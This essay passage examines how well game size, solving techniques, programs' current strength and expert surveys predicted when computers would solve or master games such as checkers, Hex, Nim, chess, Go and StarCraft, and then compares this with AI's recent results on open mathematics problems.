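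These groups are small, and sorting games by method is easier once we know which method worked. The same issue arises in the debate about solving games, which has more cases and clearer dates.

### What makes a game solvable

van den Herik and colleagues divided games by whether they had few or many positions and a small or large tree. If both numbers were small, any method could solve the game. A game with few positions but a large tree called for brute force, and one with many positions but a small tree called for knowledge about the game. They considered games with large numbers for both unsolvable by any method.

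Heule and Rothkrantz objected that this did not explain the games that researchers had actually solved. They argued that size settles the matter only for very small games, with up to about 10^10 positions or 10^20 end points. Beyond that, it depends on whether the game allows techniques that shorten the proof:

- Retrograde analysis, the method behind Chinook's endgame databases, suits games in which pieces leave the board.
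- A transposition table stores results, so that a program doesn't have to solve the same position twice when it arises from a different order of moves.
- Threat sequences cut out most of the tree, as in qubic and go-moku.
- Winning patterns settle the result from one part of the board.

The researchers gave each game up to three marks for each technique. Qubic, connect-four and go-moku each got eight marks, and awari, the last of the eight games to be solved, got four. In 20 of the 23 pairs with different scores and dates, the game with more marks was solved first. All three exceptions involve pentominoes, a puzzle-like game that got no marks but was small enough to solve without special techniques.

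By comparison, AI beat humans later at the game with the larger tree in only 14 of 26 pairs, and at the game with more positions in 11 of 25. Neither measure predicted the order better than chance. Adding checkers and Othello improves the score for tree size only slightly, to 24 of 43. *Solution Methods for Two Player Games* (Müller, 2023) reports that a search of about 10^18 positions had just proved Othello a draw.

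Heule and Rothkrantz chose the techniques after seeing which ones had solved the games, though, so their predictions are a fairer test. They thought that checkers and Hex on a 15×15 board would probably be solved within the decade. Researchers solved checkers in 2007, but by 2023, Müller's list of solved Hex boards went only to 10×10, and only for an opening move in the centre. So the techniques explain past results better than size does, but they are not yet a reliable way to forecast new ones.

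There is also a mathematical reason why size can mislead. Boige, Boumaza and Scherrer (2025), in *AlphaBeta is not as good as you think*, built artificial games in which every position has the same number of moves and every game has the same length. They then changed only how wins and losses were arranged in the tree. In the easiest arrangement, the work of solving a game grows by a factor of √b for each ply, where b is the branching factor. In the hardest, it grows by

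(b − 1 + √(b² + 14b + 1)) / 4.

With 35 moves per position, as in chess, these factors are about 5.9 and 18.9. Searching ten plies therefore takes roughly 100,000 times as much work in the harder game as in the easier one, although their trees are the same size. Real games aren't random trees, but they can also differ in ways that branching factor and game length don't measure.

### Hex with one method and a growing board

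Jones's experiments isolate the effect of board size. He trained about 200 AlphaZero-style programs on Hex boards from 3×3 to 9×9, with networks of different sizes and training runs of different lengths. The program MoHex can play perfectly on all of these boards, so he could measure how close each of his programs came to perfect play.

Each time the board grew by one row and one column, the computing power needed for perfect play rose about sevenfold, and the power needed to play any better than random rose about fourfold. On a given board, a program with twice its opponent's computing power won about two-thirds of the time.

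Board size therefore has a large and regular effect, but a much smaller one than the growth of the game tree suggests. A 3×3 board can be filled in 9!, or about 4 × 10^5, orders and a 9×9 board in 81!, or about 6 × 10^120, which is about 10^115 times as many. The computing power rose sevenfold with each of the six steps in board size, or about 118,000-fold in total. On average, ten times as much computing was enough for a tree 10^23 times larger.

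Jones could also predict the results on larger boards from those on smaller ones, and the prediction improved as he included more boards. Performance improved smoothly, though he had wondered whether it would jump suddenly. On the 9×9 board, near-perfect play took a little under three hours of training on one graphics card. If the trend continued, 11×11 would take about six days and 13×13 about 300 days.

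Jones warned that the smooth pattern might be special to Hex, whose rules are very simple. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) cites similar results for computing power in Connect Four and Pentago, so the pattern isn't unique to Hex. But all of these are small games with no hidden information, and the experiments used a method that already worked. A forecaster in 1997 could not have made this kind of estimate for Go, because nobody had yet built a program whose results could be extrapolated.

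### Nim and the limits of self-play

Nim is the opposite case, a very simple game that proved hard for a method that mastered Go. Zhou and Riis (2022), in *Impartial Games*, trained an AlphaZero-style program on Nim with piles of 1, 3, 5, 7 matches and so on. It could play well on small boards but not on boards with ten or more piles. A ten-pile board has about 3.7 billion positions, far fewer than Go's 10^170, and anyone who knows the binary rule can work out the right move in any of them.

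Nim is hard for neural networks to learn because the rule for who is winning depends on parity, meaning whether a number is odd or even. Suppose every remaining pile has one match. The player about to move wins if the number of piles is odd and loses if it is even. If one part of the board is covered and might hold either zero or one match, the rest gives no clue about who is winning. In Go or chess, most of the board usually gives a fairly good idea, and neural networks learn well from such partial clues.

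Self-play makes this worse because training labels all of the winner's positions in a practice game as good, even those it should have lost. In most games these errors average out, but parity is very hard to learn from examples with many wrong labels. On larger boards, the network's evaluations were no better than chance, so they could not guide the search to better moves. Changing the training settings did little to help.

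Zhou and Riis distinguish between a champion, which wins from the normal starting position, and an expert, which finds the best move in every position. For example, on a board with one pile of two matches and 100 piles of one, a program can win by memorising a single first move, removing the pile of two, without learning anything about parity. Riis said in Queen Mary University of London's *AI's game-playing still has flaws, research shows* (2026) that strong performance alone does not prove that a system has learned the underlying principle. KataGo has a similar gap, since it beats strong players but is weak against rings of stones.

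The same weakness can appear in chess. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, missed a forced checkmate in five moves even after examining more than a million positions. Zhou and Riis note that ordinary alpha-beta search would typically find such a mate almost at once.

The Nim result applies to one family of methods, and a few lines of code can play the game perfectly. In Sprouts, a related game, players connect dots with lines that may not cross. Müller reports that earlier programs had solved it for up to 11 starting dots. By 2012, Julien Lemoine and Simon Viennot had solved it for every number up to 44, using a search based on the mathematical theory of Nim.

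## What experts forecast and how the forecasts turned out

Forecasts made in advance are a harder test than matching games' features to dates already known. Experts predicted fairly well how strong board-game programs would be in ten years, and nearly all their clear misses were too optimistic. Their guesses about chess varied far more, and a simple extrapolation of ratings was as accurate as the median expert.

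### Forecasts for 2000

In 1990 Victor Allis, Jaap van den Herik and Bob Herschberg sorted fifteen games by how well they expected programs to play in 2000. They used five levels: solved, clearly above the best human, equal to the world champion, grandmaster (able to beat most human players) and amateur. Allis reprinted the list in 1994, and Hsu's copy adds Go on a 9×9 board.

| Game | Forecast for 2000 | What happened | Verdict |
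|---|---|---|---|
| Connect-four | solved | proof in 1988 | known beforehand |
| Qubic | solved | proof in 1980 | already true |
| Nine men's morris | solved | proof by 1995 | right |
| Go-moku | solved | proof in 1994 | right |
| Awari | solved | proof in 2002 or 2003 | too optimistic |
| Checkers | above champion | above by 1996 | right |
| Othello | above champion | above by 1994 | right |
| Scrabble | above champion | above by 2001 | right |
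| Backgammon | above champion | about equal in 2001 | too optimistic |
| Renju | above champion | one version solved in 2000 | unclear |
| Chess | equal to champion | match win in 1997 | right |
| Draughts | equal to champion | close in 1994 | probably right |
| Chinese chess | grandmaster | strong professional level by 2007 | unclear |
| Bridge | grandmaster | amateur in 1994 | probably too optimistic |
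| Go, 9×9 | grandmaster | first win against a professional in 2007 | probably too optimistic |
| Go | amateur | amateur | right |

The 2001 entries come from Schaeffer's *A Gamut of Games* (2001). The earlier of the two awari dates is from the University of Alberta's *Solved Games*.

Connect-four and qubic hardly count as forecasts, because proofs already existed for both. The three researchers knew about the one for connect-four but not the one for qubic. Of the other 14 forecasts, seven were right and the one for draughts probably was too. Four were too optimistic, though the awari result came only two or three years late and the backgammon forecast was one level too high.

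Renju is the only game for which a forecast may have been too cautious. Researchers solved a version of it in 2000, but Allis had already explained that the 1990 forecast was a compromise. He expected the game without opening restrictions to be solved, but expected programs to reach only grandmaster strength in the professional game.

By 1994, Allis thought the 1990 forecast for bridge had been somewhat optimistic, which was a sensible correction. But he also wrote that it was unclear whether the best chess players would lose to a program within the next decade. Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, so the 1990 forecast for chess was better than his 1994 assessment.

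### Forecasts for 2010

In 2000 van den Herik, Uiterwijk and van Rijswijck made a similar list for 2010, which they published in their 2002 survey. They expected awari, checkers and Othello to be solved. They expected programs to be stronger than the human champion at chess, draughts, Scrabble and backgammon, and as strong as the champion at 9×9 Go, Chinese chess, Hex and Amazons. They forecast grandmaster level for bridge and shogi, champion level or higher for Lines of Action, and still only amateur level for full-size Go.

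Nine of these forecasts have a reasonably clear result. The six for awari, checkers, chess, Scrabble, shogi and Go were right. The other three were too optimistic. The proof for Othello came in 2023, professionals were still beating programs at 9×9 Go in 2014, and programs didn't overtake people on large Hex boards until about 2020. There is too little evidence to score the forecasts for the other six games.

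Some of the correct forecasts were easy to make. Scrabble programs were already better than people by 2001, and the Go forecast only required programs to stay at the same level. The checkers forecast was more impressive, because the 2007 proof needed years of computation that had barely restarted when the survey appeared.

The survey also forecast how large a game researchers could solve by having a computer list every position. According to Scheuring (2010), in *Solved Games (I)*, it put the limit at 10^13 positions, up from 10^11. The team that solved checkers listed 39 trillion endgame positions (about 4 × 10^13) and used search to avoid listing the rest of the game's roughly 10^21 positions. The forecast was therefore about right for how many positions computers could list, but it couldn't be used to predict which games would be solved. Scheuring compared the limit with all 10^21 positions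 and thought researchers had far exceeded it.

### Size or playing strength?

In 1990 the forecasters generally expected less progress at games with larger game trees. Twelve games on their list have an estimated tree size. There are 51 pairs of these games that the forecasters placed at different levels, leaving out one pair tied on tree size. In 43 of them, they expected programs to do worse at the game with the larger tree. That doesn't show they reasoned from size, because programs in 1990 were also weaker at most of the larger games.

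Allis's reasons were mostly about the programs, such as how little attention Chinese chess had received. He expected people to stay ahead at bridge and Go for at least another decade because programs still played at an amateur level and couldn't learn from experience. He saw no obstacle in Scrabble.

Awari and 9×9 Go help to separate the two explanations, because both are small games and programs seem to have taken longer at both than the forecasters expected.

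Scrabble and bridge both have hidden information, but programs did much better at Scrabble. A Scrabble player can't see the opponent's letters or know which letters will come next, but programs made up for this with a complete dictionary. They compared possible words by the points each would score, the openings it would leave for the opponent and the usefulness of the letters they would keep. Once the bag is empty, each player can work out which letters the other holds, so a program can search ahead as in chess.

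In bridge, partners use bids to describe their cards, and different pairs use different systems. A program has to work out what a bid reveals and then use that information when it plays the cards. Allis reported that programs did both badly. In 1990, a forecaster who based predictions on hidden information would have expected Scrabble and bridge to take about equally long. Looking at how well the programs played would have suggested a much earlier win at Scrabble. Programs also beat people at Scrabble before they did at shogi, Arimaa or Go, which weakens the link between hidden information and late wins.

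Programs' current strength was therefore the better guide to the next six to ten years, partly because it already reflects the rules, the available methods and past effort. It works best when programs keep improving by the same method. It was little help in predicting the new methods that worked in Go in 2015, or how quickly programs would overtake people at Arimaa and Stratego.

### When would a program beat the world chess champion?

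Chess has the best-documented individual forecasts. At the 1989 computer chess championship in Edmonton, 43 computer scientists and strong players estimated when a program would beat the human champion. David Levy and Monty Newborn published the answers in a 1991 book, and *Computer will defeat W.C. in Year X?* (Whitley, 1993) summarised them for an online chess group. The table compares some of the estimates with 1997, the year Deep Blue won its match.

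| Forecast | Made in | Predicted year | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levy's extrapolation of ratings | 1986 | 1994 | 3 years early |
| Feng-hsiung Hsu | 1989 | 1994 | 3 years early |
| Larry Kaufman | 1989 | 1995 | 2 years early |
| Median of the survey | 1989 | about 2000 | 3 years late |
| Robert Hyatt | 1989 | 2000 | 3 years late |
| Mean of the survey | 1989 | 2005 | 8 years late |
| Levy's own guess | 1989 | 2014 | 17 years late |
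| Hyatt's new guess | 1993 | 2010–2020 | 13–23 years late |

The mean leaves out people who answered "never", such as David Cahlander, so it understates the group's pessimism. Feng-hsiung Hsu, who helped design Deep Blue, was among the most optimistic. He may have known more than the others about coming advances, but he was also predicting the success of his own work.

Levy extrapolated from program ratings from 1967 to 1985. Ratings he had published earlier show why his forecast came close. The best programs gained about 67 points a year between 1974 and 1983, when they reached about 2200. At that rate, they would have reached Kasparov's 1990 rating of roughly 2800 in about 1992.

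The growth of computing power gives a similar date. Richard Title, another member of the online group, cited a rule of thumb that searching one ply deeper was worth about 200 rating points. A program at 2200 would then need three more plies to reach 2800. Each extra ply multiplies the work of alpha-beta search by √35 at best, so three plies take

35^(3/2) ≈ 207

times as much. If chess computers doubled in speed every 18 months, that would take about 11.5 years, from 1983 to early 1995. The calculation uses the branching factor, but it also needs a working method and a measured link between depth and strength. Chess had both in the 1980s, while Go had neither.

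Levy's own guess in 1989 was twenty years later than the date he extrapolated. He evidently didn't expect the trend to continue, understandably, since ratings might have levelled off as programs met better players, much as Go programs stalled after 2012.

Hyatt, who wrote the champion program Cray Blitz, used the isolated passed pawn to explain why he had become more pessimistic by 1993. No enemy pawn can stop such a pawn and no friendly pawn can defend it, so it can win the game or become a weakness. Hyatt could usually tell which, but his program couldn't search far enough to find out. He expected Kasparov to survive a program's tactics and then exploit its mistakes in judging such positions.

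He was right about the weakness but overestimated how much it would matter. In the same message, he wrote that a program searching 14 plies would be almost overwhelming tactically, and doubted that Deep Blue would get that far. Its basic search reached about 13 plies, which was enough to win the match. An expert who works on a program every day knows its faults well, and may therefore underestimate how far it can get despite them.

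Group members also disagreed about what "defeat" meant. One of them, Don Wedding, predicted that a program would win a single game in 1996 and a match in 2020. The first date was right and the second was 23 years late. Whitley took the question to mean that the program had to be clearly superior to the champion. Programs may not have met that standard until sometime between 1997 and 2007, in which case the survey's mean of 2005 could be one of the best forecasts and Levy's extrapolation one of the worst.

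Levy's forecasts for other games erred in both directions. In HuffPost's *The Games Computers Play*, he recalled correctly predicting that no Go program would win a match against a professional by 1994. He expected champion-level Go in about 2035, nineteen years too late. But Allis records that in 1989 Levy thought existing technology was good enough for a champion-level bridge program, and five years later the best programs still played at an amateur level.

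### What AI researchers expected in 2016

Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 352 machine-learning researchers in 2016 for *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* The researchers estimated when AI would have an even chance of being able to do each of various tasks, some of which involved games.

The median forecast was that AI would win the World Series of Poker in three to four years, or about 2020. No program has entered the tournament, but Pluribus beat professionals at six-player no-limit hold'em in 2019, so the forecast was close.

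The median forecast for StarCraft II was about six years, or 2022. The program had to win at least half of its games against the best players, using only video of the screen. AlphaStar met neither condition, and no later program appears to have met both by early December 2026. Korzekwa's smaller survey in 2019 was also too optimistic. Both forecasts depended on whether a well-funded team would keep working on the game.

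The Go question shows how much a forecast can depend on the conditions set. AlphaGo had just beaten Lee Sedol, so Grace and colleagues asked when a program would beat the best players after practising on only as many games as they had played. They estimated that Lee had played about 50,000 games, while AlphaGo's value network alone had learned from 30 million. The median answer was almost 18 years, or about 2034. No program appears to have beaten the best players under this limit yet.

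The researchers gave a date 18 years after AlphaGo's win for a game with the same rules. No measure of Go's complexity could explain that difference, which comes entirely from how much practice the program gets.

Grace and colleagues did not ask about Diplomacy or Stratego, but they did ask when AI would routinely choose and prove theorems good enough for the best mathematics journals. The median answer was about 43 years, or around 2059. That forecast now looks decades too late, although AI systems in 2026 haven't fully met the description because they have mostly solved problems that people gave them.

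### Did the type of problem predict AI's results in mathematics?

Mathematicians have recently faced a question similar to the one about games: which kinds of open problem would AI solve first? Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) reported that, as of August 2026, AI's greatest successes had been with problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Mathematicians were studying what made those problems unusual, hoping to learn how AI might change the rest of mathematics.

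In October OpenAI released results on 372 open problems from most broad areas of mathematics. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI's model had attempted about 4,000 problems, so it made progress on about 9 percent of them. It fully solved 63 percent of the 372 and settled special cases of another 27 percent. On 20 November Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's Claude models.

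djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 had fallen in the previous six months, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. The analysis also tested the idea that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples. That idea is plausible because one example is enough to disprove a general statement, while a proof has to cover every case. But among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up only a fifth of AI's results, compared with a quarter of people's results over the past decade. Leech and colleagues found almost the same share, 21 percent, in OpenAI's release.

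These shares count against the idea, but they don't show how often the model succeeds on each kind of problem. If 10 percent of the 4,000 problems OpenAI tried had a counterexample, the model found 78 of 400, or about 20 percent, and made progress on 8 percent of the other problems. If 30 percent had one, it found fewer than 7 percent of them and made progress on more than 10 percent of the rest. Nobody knows how many have a counterexample, because most of the 4,000 problems are still open. The comparison with human results is the best available substitute, although people may choose different problems to work on.

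Whether a conjecture has a counterexample may affect how hard it is to settle, but forecasters can't use this because nobody knows the answer until someone finds a counterexample or proves that none exists. By contrast, anyone can count the legal moves in Go before a program masters it.

Known obstacles were not a reliable guide either. One of OpenAI's results concerns whether any algorithm can decide if an equation has a solution in fractions. Mathematicians had answered the question for whole numbers in 1970. To extend that proof, they needed a certain kind of formula that picks out the whole numbers among the fractions, but nobody could find one. According to Leech and colleagues, the model's proof doesn't use such a formula. Deep Blue also won without solving Hyatt's problem with pawns.

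A game has exact rules that determine who wins, so a program can play millions of games and learn from every result. Mathematics comes close to this because software such as Lean can check a proof step by step, and 42 percent of OpenAI's results came with a complete check of this kind. But a person still has to confirm that the statement in Lean is the one mathematicians meant.

Mathematics also has no opponent, and one correct proof settles a problem for good, without the repeated wins needed to rule out luck against a champion. The rules of proof are the same for an easy exercise as for the Riemann hypothesis, so measuring their complexity can't show which problem will take longer. Most other work has neither exact rules nor a quick and reliable check of the result, so games and mathematics are unusually favourable cases for AI.
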